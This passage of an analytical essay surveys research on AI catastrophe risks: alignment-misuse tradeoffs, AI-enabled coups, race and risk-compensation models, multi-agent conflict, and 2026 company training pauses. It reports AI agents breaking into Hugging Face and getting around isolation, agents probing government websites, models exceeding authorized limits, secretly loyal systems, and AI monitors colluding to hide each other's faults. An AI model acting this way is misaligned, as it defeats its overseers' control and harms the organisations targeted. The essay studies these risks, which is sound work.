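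A tradeoff doesn't make alignment research a mistake. Let *a* be the chance that AGI is aligned, *t* the chance of a takeover catastrophe if it is not, and *m* the chance of a misuse catastrophe if it is. On the simplifying assumption that each catastrophe can happen only in its own case, the total risk is

(1 − a) × t + a × m.

Suppose t is 50 per cent and m is 10 per cent. Raising the chance of alignment from 50 to 90 per cent increases the risk from misuse from 5 to 9 per cent, but reduces the risk of takeover from 25 to 5 per cent, so the total falls from 30 to 14 per cent. Better alignment lowers the total whenever t is larger than m, so the disagreement is about which is larger. Friederich's point about time is a reason to think that m could be very large in the long run. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not try to settle this, and say that alignment techniques may be worth using even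 if they always increase misuse.

### Who could turn alignment techniques to bad ends?

Whether alignment research increases misuse in practice depends on the techniques. In one common family, *learning from feedback*, people or another AI model compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind these evaluators prefer. Companies use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to a criminal. Harmlessness training is meant to counter that, but users keep finding prompts that get around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it. When researchers at Anthropic introduced a version of the technique in 2022, they acknowledged that it would also make harmful systems easier to train.

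Another technique is *representation engineering*. Researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a trait, such as honesty or a tendency to seek power, and then adjust it. They can use it to make a model either more honest or less honest.

How dangerous a technique is depends largely on who can apply it, which in turn depends on what access people have to the model.

| Who | Access | What they can do |
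|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | They send the model requests | Look for prompts that defeat its safeguards |
| Customers whom the company allows to train the model further | They supply their own training examples | Weaken or replace its earlier training |
| Developers, thieves, and anyone who downloads a published model | They have the whole model | Retrain it freely and alter its internal representations |

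Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by developers the most straightforward case, since developers change how models behave as part of their job. Even if a company has decent staff and good internal rules, a government or a dictator could force the staff to change the model's aims.

The reply most favourable to alignment is that AGI with stable goals could refuse to take part in misuse, and would be very good at refusing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that this could help, but they doubt that customers want an assistant that resists instructions, and they worry that training will make systems obedient before it makes them hard to exploit. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers misled Claude about the purpose of the work, fits this pattern on a small scale.

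There is little direct evidence about how much alignment techniques add to the danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies from 2024 in which access to a language model made no significant difference to the quality of people's plans for a biological attack. They also cite company reports from 2025 which suggest that newer models help more. Neither the studies nor the reports separate the effect of alignment training from that of greater ability. An experiment could separate them by giving three similar groups of volunteers different versions of the same model: one without feedback training, one trained only to be helpful, and one with full safety training. All the volunteers would attempt a harmless task that required the same skills as a dangerous one. The tradeoff would look serious if helpfulness training greatly improved the volunteers' results and safety training removed little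 of that improvement.

### Keeping powerful AI in few hands

One way to prevent misuse is to let fewer people use dangerous models. Terrorists and criminals would find it harder to get access, but the people who kept access would become more powerful relative to everyone else.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what a small group could do with AI that surpassed the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. According to Forethought's summary, the people most likely to attempt a coup are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and even established democracies would be at risk. Coups have usually needed help from many people, some of whom may refuse, but AI systems could do their work instead. An institution's leaders might insist that its AI workforce be loyal to them alone. Someone might also train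 a system to be secretly loyal to them, in a way that is hard to detect, or a few officials might have access to abilities that nobody else had.

The danger could begin before a company released anything. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about systems that companies use internally, warns that a company could acquire cyberweapons and intelligence analysis capabilities like a state's, without the democratic checks that states face. Power could also shift without anyone plotting it, because a government might come to rely so heavily on a company's AI for its most important operations that it could no longer risk opposing the company.

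A small lead could also become a large one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what happens if AI makes growth speed up. If two countries are on the same growth path but one is a year ahead, the leader has about 9 per cent more output than the other when output doubles every eight years, and twice as much when it doubles every year. The leader could use this temporary advantage to buy up minerals, materials for making chips or the best sites for power stations before others saw how much they would matter. If armies came to depend on AI, a cyber-attack could give the attacker control of the victim's weapons rather than just disable them.

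These dangers are the main argument for wide access. If many groups have powerful AI, no single group can easily dominate the rest. Researchers outside the big companies can also study published models and find their faults. But publishing a model lets anyone remove its safeguards, and the developer can no longer ensure that people use an aligned version. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are unsure which effect is larger, but expect that publishing a model would raise one risk and lower the other in some realistic situations.

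A simple model with invented numbers shows why the safest number of groups with powerful AI may be neither one nor very many. Suppose a single group has a 20 per cent chance of seizing power, and that with n equally strong groups the chance falls to 20/n per cent because they restrain one another. Each group also has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of launching a catastrophic attack that the others can't stop. The total risk is about 20 per cent with one group, just under 3 per cent with 14, and about 63 per cent with a thousand. Wider access would be safer if the groups could stop most attacks. If they colluded or went to war, 14 groups might be no safer than one.

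Davidson and colleagues also recommend that AI projects share their best systems with several stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They want rules against misuse, checks for secret loyalties and closer public oversight of the leading projects. These measures would spread control among institutions that can watch one another, without giving every individual a copy of the model.

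Preventing coups might also make AI takeover less likely. A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that a person who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power. Most people would oppose the coup, so the plotter would have few human helpers to keep the AI under control. If the AI was misaligned, it could keep the power for itself. The formula for total risk leaves this out because it counts misuse as a risk only when AI is aligned.

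### Would preventing an accident prevent a ban?

Safety work might also increase existential risk if people respond only to disasters. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with their Crucial Scenario. In 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Since the city survives, nobody restricts further research. In 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Without the technology, the first system would have destroyed the city, but the shock might have led to a ban in time.

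Suppose 100,000 people live in the city. Counting only the eight billion or so people alive today, losing the city would save more lives than it took if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small or be sure of its direction. Governments might respond by banning the research or by moving it into secret military programmes. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. They point out that preventing any particular accident certainly avoids the direct harm and may hardly change the chance of a ban.

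Their own account of which accidents lead to bans also counts against the scenario. The accident has to be large and clearly caused by AI, and it must not seem easy to fix. But a safety technology could have stopped the accident in the scenario, so the survivors might well demand that technology rather than a ban.

People have sometimes restricted or abandoned a technology after it proved dangerous, but not always. Cappelen and colleagues mention the *Hindenburg* disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, which injured nobody but made it much harder to build nuclear plants in the United States. Aeroplanes were already replacing airships, however, and American orders for reactors had fallen sharply before the meltdown, which weakens both examples. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year and car crashes more than a million, yet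 neither has led to a general ban on the technology responsible. Cappelen and colleagues add that none of the restrictions has lasted anything like the thousands of years that their argument is about.

Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that a near-accident could be enough to produce a ban. The event in 2030 was a near-accident, so the developers could have prevented the disaster and then told everyone how close it had been. They recommend research on *accident leveraging*, which means turning accidents and near-accidents into support for a ban. The best evidence for their worry would be comparable cases in which governments ignored well-publicized near-accidents but imposed lasting restrictions after people had died. If well-publicized near-accidents usually led to lasting restrictions as often as deaths did, there would be little conflict between preventing accidents and learning from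 them.

The worry already matters for policy. A government can require developers to get a licence before releasing a model, or let them release it and make them pay for any harm. Cappelen and colleagues think people who hope for a ban may have reason to prefer the second approach, because it prevents fewer accidents and accidents could build support for a ban. Relying on this would be very risky, because the effect is uncertain and the first serious accident might be a large one.

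### Visible and hidden problems

Wei Dai, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), argues that some safety work could do harm even without an accident. A problem is *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow a system's release until it is solved. It is *illegible* if they overlook it or don't understand it. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay release, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

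For example, suppose a company has a visible problem that will take four years to solve and a hidden one that will take ten. It releases its system as soon as it has solved the visible problem, so the hidden one remains for six years after release. If extra researchers solve the visible problem in three years, the hidden one remains for seven. But if someone convinces the company early on that the hidden problem is serious, it will wait the full ten years to release the system. That is why Dai thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

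A typical visible problem is a model's willingness to help terrorists make biological weapons. Hidden problems are harder to illustrate, because most people don't recognize them as problems. Dai's examples in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* include the possibility that AI systems will make serious philosophical mistakes and the possibility that the economy after AGI will concentrate wealth and power.

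Solving alignment could therefore increase misuse in two ways, by giving people better tools and by giving them those tools sooner. Dai criticizes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, for concentrating on takeover by misaligned AI. If someone then found a way to align AI, the public would see no more reason to delay superintelligence, although other dangers would remain.

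Several commenters doubted that leaders wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release systems regardless of remaining faults, fixing a visible fault makes those systems safer without making their release earlier. Dai replied that the argument would still apply to any problems that do delay release. That is true, but there may be few such problems.

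Another reply, which Dai attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that solving visible problems can be a step toward solving hidden ones. Researchers who learn to align today's models may gain the knowledge they need to align far more capable ones. Dai answers that other problems, even less visible, may be safer to work on. A commenter suggested instead that most of the philosophical problems could wait until after AGI, provided it was corrigible. But someone would then have to decide who was allowed to correct it, and this same weakness leaves corrigible systems open to misuse.

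Another reason to work on hidden problems is that companies have to solve many of the visible ones anyway to sell their products, so an outside researcher who works on those may add little. This supports much of Dai's advice even if work on visible problems does no harm. But it doesn't show which neglected problems are worth the effort, and another commenter suspected that many are neglected for good reason.

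Records of how companies decide when to release their systems could help test the argument. It would be stronger if companies often held a system back because of one safety problem and released it soon after fixing that problem. It would be weaker if release dates mostly followed rivals' launches or the supply of computer chips. Even good evidence that fixes bring releases forward would not show that the remaining problems were serious enough to outweigh the benefit of the fix.

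### Measures that help with several dangers

Some measures make more than one kind of catastrophe less likely. One is protecting a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a thief who has the weights can do almost anything the developer can, including retraining the model for a new purpose. They note that even the CIA, the National Security Agency, Google and Microsoft have suffered severe breaches. Better security would make it harder for criminals and hostile states to steal a model, and could also make it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself to computers outside the developer's control.

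Securing the weights does little to stop a coup by people inside the company. But it does not have to concentrate power further, because a company can guard the weights and still let many people use the model on its computers, including outside auditors, public agencies and independent researchers. Publishing the weights would also give these groups access, but it would give everyone else the same access.

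Checking AI systems for secret loyalties could help prevent AI takeover as well as coups. A system that secretly serves a company's chief executive and one that secretly pursues its own goals might both behave well when they thought they were being watched. Methods that expose one might therefore expose the other, although a system deliberately trained to serve a person might show different signs from one whose goals had gone wrong by accident.

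Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term *uniform improvements* for social measures that lower the risk of either takeover or misuse without raising the other. Their examples include slowing races between developers, having independent experts assess systems before release, making developers legally liable for harm, and requiring companies that supply computing power to check who their customers are. They argue that there is no clear reason to expect any of these measures to make takeover more likely, even if it works very well against misuse. This is a sensible starting point, but a measure's effect on each risk can depend on its details. If Dai is right, for instance, an assessment that covered only well-known dangers could speed up the release of a system with less obvious faults. Assessors could reduce this risk by treating a pass as evidence about the dangers they tested for, rather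 than as permission to release the system.

Among technical approaches, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour work on *robustness*, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or hostile requests. This would make safeguards harder to get around, and it would not give anyone finer control over the system's goals. But a very robust system with badly chosen goals could be harder to correct. They also see promise in *AI control*, which limits the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned. Developers could adapt some of its methods to catch misuse, for example by using information about who is using which system and how.

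However, a company that monitors its customers may not monitor its own leaders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore want safety tests to cover misuse by developers and by people who steal the system, as well as by ordinary users. To test for misuse by developers, someone outside the company would need access to the system and the freedom to report their findings.

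## How do competition and conflict change the other risks?

A slower race between AI developers could make both takeover and misuse less likely, because competition affects how carefully people guard against each. A war fought with AI could itself be the catastrophe, but rivalry can also cause accidents and misuse without any fighting. A forecaster who counts only wars will leave out those accidents and misuse.

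*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives examples from earlier rivalries. During the Cold War, pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, and false alarms in early-warning systems brought the two sides close to nuclear war. More recently, criminals stole and used cyberweapons that the US government had developed. These were accidents and misuse, but the governments had built the weapons for use against rivals. President Eisenhower knowingly accepted a higher risk of unintended nuclear war when he authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded.

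### A race in which caution costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would give up to win a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

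A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 1, the least capable team possible can tie with the most capable one if the first takes no precautions and the second takes all of them.

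Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, d, raises its chance of winning by d/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, since the rival's AI would have worked with probability s. But with n teams in the race, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added d to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

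s = µ/(e × n).

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams choose complete safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

When two teams compete with e = 1 and µ = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. A single team without rivals would take every precaution, because it would gain nothing from speed. The race therefore accounts for all the risk, even though the disaster would be an accident.

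The table shows the chance of disaster when a single feature of this case changes, and how that chance depends on what the teams know.

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Skill matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

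Lower enmity reduces the risk because teams have less to gain from beating each other. Adding teams raises the risk here because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by dropping its precautions.

Knowledge increases the risk in every row. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. In the first row, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. The winner has an average capability of two-thirds, and so an average safety level of one-third.

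If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to overtake it, so winning would be worth 0.3 to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth the same, because the leader has a 60 per cent chance of success and a rival's success is worth 0.5 to the runner-up (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). A leader with a smaller lead has to take more risk to stay ahead.

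Keeping capabilities secret can still do harm, because secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that lowers enmity. Adding teams can reduce risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because having more teams makes it more likely that a strong and cautious one will win. If the importance of skill (µ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

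These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or e for real companies. The teams in the model also can't wait, merge or sign an agreement, any of which might make the race safer. But the model shows how the chance of an accident can depend on rivalry even when every team would prefer to avoid one. In that case, the risk of an accident can't be estimated separately from the risk of conflict, because the estimate requires an assumption about how hostile the competitors will be.

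### When developers spend safety gains on speed

Alignment research could make safety cheaper without reducing the risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces a model of the tradeoff between safety and performance in which this can happen. For example, researchers could find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, but the systems that companies deploy several years later could be as dangerous as before.

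The explanation is *risk compensation*, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer. With seat belts and bicycle helmets, this usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, but with competing AI developers it might cancel all of it.

Suppose a company's risk of disaster is 0.4 per cent for each unit of performance, and it operates at 10 units, with a risk of 4 per cent. A new method halves the risk per unit. If competition pushes the company to 20 units, its risk is 4 per cent again. But if nobody can build a system above 15 units, the company stops at 15 and its risk falls to 3 per cent. A reckless company that was already at 15 units would see its risk fall from 6 per cent to 3, because it could not raise performance any further.

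Modeling Cooperation suggests that safety advances may help most when companies care little about safety, because companies that have been cautious have more room to become reckless. In the model, an advance increases total risk only under restrictive assumptions about how the advance works and how competition decides the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers this outcome very unlikely in practice.

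Stafford and colleagues find such reversals under less unusual conditions. In their model, two states compete for a decisive advantage from a new technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and, in each period, a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state can wait or use the most powerful version it can build. At level 2 it can also use a weaker version that it understands better, with less risk of disaster. At level 3 the technology is completely safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

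In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. Suppose the most powerful version has a 22 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. Both states then wait, and if the laggard catches up they use only the weaker version, which has a 5 per cent chance of causing one. Following the model's rules through gives a total risk of about 4 per cent. If research reduces the risk of the powerful version to 16 per cent, both states use it at once, and the total rises to about 17 per cent. Further research brings the total down again, but even with a 5 per cent risk per use, it would be about 5 per cent. (These totals assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available.)

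Autonomous weapons might follow this pattern. According to Stafford and colleagues, the major powers had not fielded fully autonomous robotic weapons as of 2022 because they feared terrible mistakes. If the weapons became safer but were still dangerous, those powers could decide to field them.

So whether better safety methods reduce total risk depends mainly on how much room developers have to change their behaviour. If they already use the most powerful system they can build, making that system safer clearly reduces the risk. If they are holding back because of the danger, a small improvement may remove their reason for caution, while a large enough one would reduce the risk even if they became bolder. Risk compensation also shrinks if a regulator can enforce a maximum level of risk, since developers can't then choose a more dangerous system just because it performs better.

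*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance, and studies how the price of computing power affects that division. A government that subsidized computing to help its own companies might unintentionally change how careful they were.

### Is a close race the most dangerous kind?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader whose capabilities are public becomes more careful as its lead grows. Stafford and colleagues find that a lead can also be dangerous, because it may leave a rival desperate. A laggard with little chance of winning does better to hold back. But if it badly wants to win and its inferior technology might work, it may use that technology before learning to control it. Catching up would let it get the same performance more safely and give it a better chance of being first to master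 the technology.

The models differ on this partly because only the one about states, not the one about teams, allows waiting for better knowledge. For real AI developers, the answer may depend on how long it takes to make a system safe. If another six months of testing would remove most of the danger, a laggard that catches up has a reason to do the testing. If it would take ten years, catching up might only add another reckless competitor.

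This makes it hard for outsiders to know whom to help. They could help a desperate laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against making either a general policy. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, because in their model enmity never lowers the total risk, whereas the effect of a lead depends on the circumstances.

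A bargain between the leader and the laggard might also work. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In some circumstances neither side would gain by breaking the pact, so no outside authority would need to enforce it. But the size of the gap between the two sides still matters when technological leadership is very valuable.

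### Would aligned AI systems still fight?

Rivalry may make alignment harder to achieve, but achieving it would not necessarily end conflict. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI systems aligned with different actors can still come into conflict if those actors' interests diverge. For example, two governments could be at war even if each had a perfectly obedient AI.

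Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference*, set aside wars that people deliberately order, since better AI design can't by itself change people's motives. They focus on *unendorsed* conflict, which results from decisions that none of the people the AIs serve would approve of after proper reflection. Technical work on conflict adds something to alignment work only if AGIs would sometimes fail to avoid costly conflict. In addition, either alignment must not be enough to prevent such conflict, or people must be able to reduce the danger even without alignment.

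Very capable AI systems might go to war even when a settlement could leave both sides better off, because each may have private evidence that it is likely to win. In a hypothetical dispute, two AGIs compete for territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. Each has private evidence that its chance of winning is 70 per cent, so each expects to gain 60 by fighting. No division of the territory gives both of them 60. If they could share their evidence and agreed that the odds were even, each would expect only 40 from fighting, and any division that gave both sides more than 40 would be better for both.

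But sharing the evidence might reveal a military weakness. A settlement can also fail because a side that is growing stronger cannot convince the other that it will keep its promises. Clifton and colleagues think that better ways to disclose information and make binding commitments could prevent some conflicts. But introducing these methods could be risky while several AGIs were competing for an early advantage, and some of the computational problems might be too hard to solve. Even good methods would not be enough if the two sides made incompatible demands, or if an AGI wanted to harm its rival as an end in itself.

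An aligned AGI would normally consult its overseers before starting a war. But consulting them might not prevent the war if the AGI had already locked in a way of bargaining that made war unavoidable. The AGI might also have unintentionally changed its overseers' preferences, so that their approval was no longer a good guide to what they would want on reflection. Or an earlier catastrophe might have left the overseers unable to correct the AGI's mistakes.

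Work on conflict could still matter if alignment failed. If developers reward AI systems for outperforming one another, the systems may learn to value a rival's failure as well as their own success. Changing the reward might prevent this spite even if the systems acquired other aims that nobody wanted. That might make outcomes worse than extinction less likely, though it would not restore human control.

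A practical objection is that aligned AI assistants could do much of this research later, and faster. That is a good reason to postpone questions that can wait, but it is less convincing for decisions an AGI might make permanent soon after it is built, such as how it responds to threats. Clifton and colleagues give reasons to think that work on conflict could make a difference, but do not estimate how likely each kind of conflict is. Alignment research may still be the better use of resources, even for someone mainly concerned about conflict.

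### Failures among many AI systems

Hammond and colleagues describe three ways groups of AI systems can fail. *Miscoordination* means that systems with the same goal fail to work together. *Conflict* means that systems with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would make at least one of them better off and none worse off. *Collusion* means that systems cooperate when people do not want them to. This definition of conflict covers overfishing a shared lake as well as war and coercion.

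To illustrate miscoordination, researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on different rules for making way for emergency vehicles. One learned the American practice of moving to the right, and the other learned the Indian practice of moving to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Without this training, the models failed in only 2 of 40.

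The experiment shows that two systems can each follow sensible rules and still get in each other's way. But the models were weak by today's standards, and real vehicles could agree on a direction if they had time to communicate. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems improve. They do not expect the same of conflict or collusion, because more capable systems can also be better at pursuing their own interests at others' expense.

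A 2024 study by Piatti and colleagues put 15 language models in charge of shared fisheries, pastures and limits on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. In another 2024 study, by Rivera and colleagues, AI agents ran eight simulated countries. All five models tested escalated in some form, even when peaceful options were available. Both studies used models that are now old, and simulated countries may be a poor guide to how governments would use AI advice in a crisis. Still, the results count against the assumption that systems trained to be helpful assistants will also avoid conflict.

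More cooperation between AI systems is not necessarily safer, because they could collude. Many proposals for controlling AI rely on one system to find faults in another, and these could fail if the two learned to hide each other's faults. Keeping systems apart may not prevent collusion, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face had got around their isolation. Being better able to make binding promises could help AI systems avoid war with one another, but also help them cooperate against people.

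Aligning each system with its user could prevent some of these failures, but it would not by itself provide rules for settling disputes between users or stop one company from using AI to extort money from another.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

A policy change in 2026 gave some support to the worry about racing. In February Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

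This closely resembles the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. A company with a small lead may think a pause would only let a less careful rival get ahead. Even if companies sincerely believe this, acting on it can leave everyone less safe, because several of them may each believe they are the careful one.

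But companies also slowed down when their systems caused trouble. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI later said in *Path to Astra* that it had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

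According to the Associated Press, OpenAI went further in September and paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. It would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

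These pauses are evidence that competitors in a race sometimes stop, but weaker evidence that they will stop before an accident. Both companies had already discovered that their agents had broken into other organizations, and further incidents could have harmed their businesses as well as the public. Anthropic's August pause also covered only some of its work, so it does not show that the company would now stop all development if it had no lead.

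The rest of the industry did not stop either. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new leading model, on 30 September, only days after OpenAI's pause became public. If OpenAI loses customers or investment because of the delay, other companies may conclude that they would lose too much by pausing. If it loses little, a pause may look less harmful to a company's business than many people had assumed.

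Some of the companies also tried to make it easier to show restraint together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination on the pace of development and for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to do the same. Evaluators could let competitors check one another's precautions without revealing everything about their capabilities. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams learn how strong their rivals are but can't use that information to support an agreement.

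Governments have taken a smaller step. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November. The channel could prevent a malfunction from being mistaken for an attack, and repeated talks might reduce hostility. But neither limits what either country can build. The Associated Press reported that President Trump had said the United States was not going to slow down.

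For now, OpenAI's decision about when to resume training may be the better test of how much competition matters. If the company waits until its new safeguards work, even while rivals release stronger models, that would be evidence that a leading developer can put safety ahead of its competitive position. If it resumes with unfinished safeguards because a rival has overtaken it, its behaviour would fit the race models fairly well.

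## Are there catastrophes that belong to no single part?

Rivalry can help cause a takeover, an attack or a war, but each of these is still a single, identifiable event. Some researchers think humanity could also be ruined by many smaller harms that it would survive individually, or by a slow loss of human influence that nobody intended.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Vredenburgh's warning that societies might weaken gradually relied on a distinction between *decisive* and *accumulative* risks from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Decisive risks come from one overwhelming event, while accumulative risks build up until a shock that society could once have absorbed makes it collapse permanently. The standard example of a decisive risk is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over factories and power stations to make more of them, and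 kills the people who might switch it off. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

Kasirzadeh's main example, set in 2040, is the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. These problems grow for years before an attack on power grids sets off the collapse. The last column of the table lists the familiar categories that the links fall into, but this classification is not Kasirzadeh's.

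| Link | What happens | Familiar category |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | People use AI to make convincing fakes and personalized propaganda, until rational public debate is almost impossible | Misuse |
| Insecurity | Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack infrastructure; small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens | Misuse |
| Surveillance and lost rights | Governments watch people constantly, AI systems profile them unfairly, and many stop saying what they think | Misuse or structural risk, depending on what the governments intend |
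| Economic destabilization | Nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone, and blocs led by the United States and China wage economic war | Structural risk and conflict |
| The trigger | An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents | Misuse, or conflict if a state is responsible |
| The crash | Markets that were already unstable collapse, and riots follow | Structural risk |
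| Failing AI systems | Faults that used to be minor disrupt hospitals and communications | Accident |
| War | Governments can no longer coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars | Conflict |

Every familiar danger except AI takeover plays a part in this catastrophe. Someone who sorted catastrophes by their trigger would call it misuse, because it began with an attack. But a healthier society might have suffered only a few terrible weeks from the same attack.

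An invented example shows how much such harms can compound. Suppose a society recovers from a long blackout if at least one of three things still works: its markets, its emergency services or public trust in official information. Normally each has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing during a blackout, so the chance that all three fail and the society doesn't recover is 0.1 per cent. If AI weakens one of them enough to raise its chance of failing to 50 per cent, the chance that all three fail rises to 0.5 per cent. If AI weakens all three that much, it rises to 12.5 per cent.

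If three specialists each studied one of these problems and assumed that the other two systems were healthy, each would report an increase of 0.4 percentage points. Their estimates would add up to 1.2 points, but the true increase is 12.4, so about nine-tenths of it cannot be attributed to any single problem.

The weakest step in Kasirzadeh's scenario is the last, from collapse to permanent collapse. Civilizations have fallen before, and others have replaced them. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected than theirs was, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread across the world, but a weaker reason to expect it to last forever. The world's economy recovered from the pandemic, and some communities depend so little on electricity and trade that they might survive a collapse and eventually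 rebuild. Something besides interconnection would have to stop them from rebuilding. The scenario's engineered pathogens or wars might, but then much of the existential risk would come from those pathogens or wars.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are prone to disaster because of how their parts fit together. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies Perrow's theory to AI. If a system is very complex and tightly coupled, minor failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, even when each part seems to be working as intended. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part quickly affects the others, leaving little time to step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they happen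 often.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson emphasizes that an accident can happen without any part failing. One of her examples is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the legs jolted as they unfolded during the descent, the sensors registered the jolt, and the software treated it as a landing and switched off the engines. The legs, sensors and software all did what their designers had specified, so an engineer who listed the ways each part could break would not have foreseen the accident.

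Something similar could happen between AI systems that belong to different companies. Suppose one system manages a power grid and disconnects any district where demand for power rises suspiciously fast. Another manages a phone network and moves traffic to wherever the power is still on. When a storm cuts power to one district, the phone system moves that district's traffic to a neighboring one, demand for power there jumps, and the grid system disconnects the second district too. This could repeat until the whole region lost power, even if both systems followed their instructions.

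Computer networks already have some of this coupling. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave*, points to an outage at Amazon's cloud-computing service on 20 October 2025, when one breakdown cut off important services for many organizations with no obvious connection to each other. Something did break, so the outage illustrates Perrow's point better than Leveson's. The damage was also temporary.

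Using AI systems to check one another may not help if they are copies of the same model. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that all the copies can make the same mistake at once, and that their agreement then looks like successful checking.

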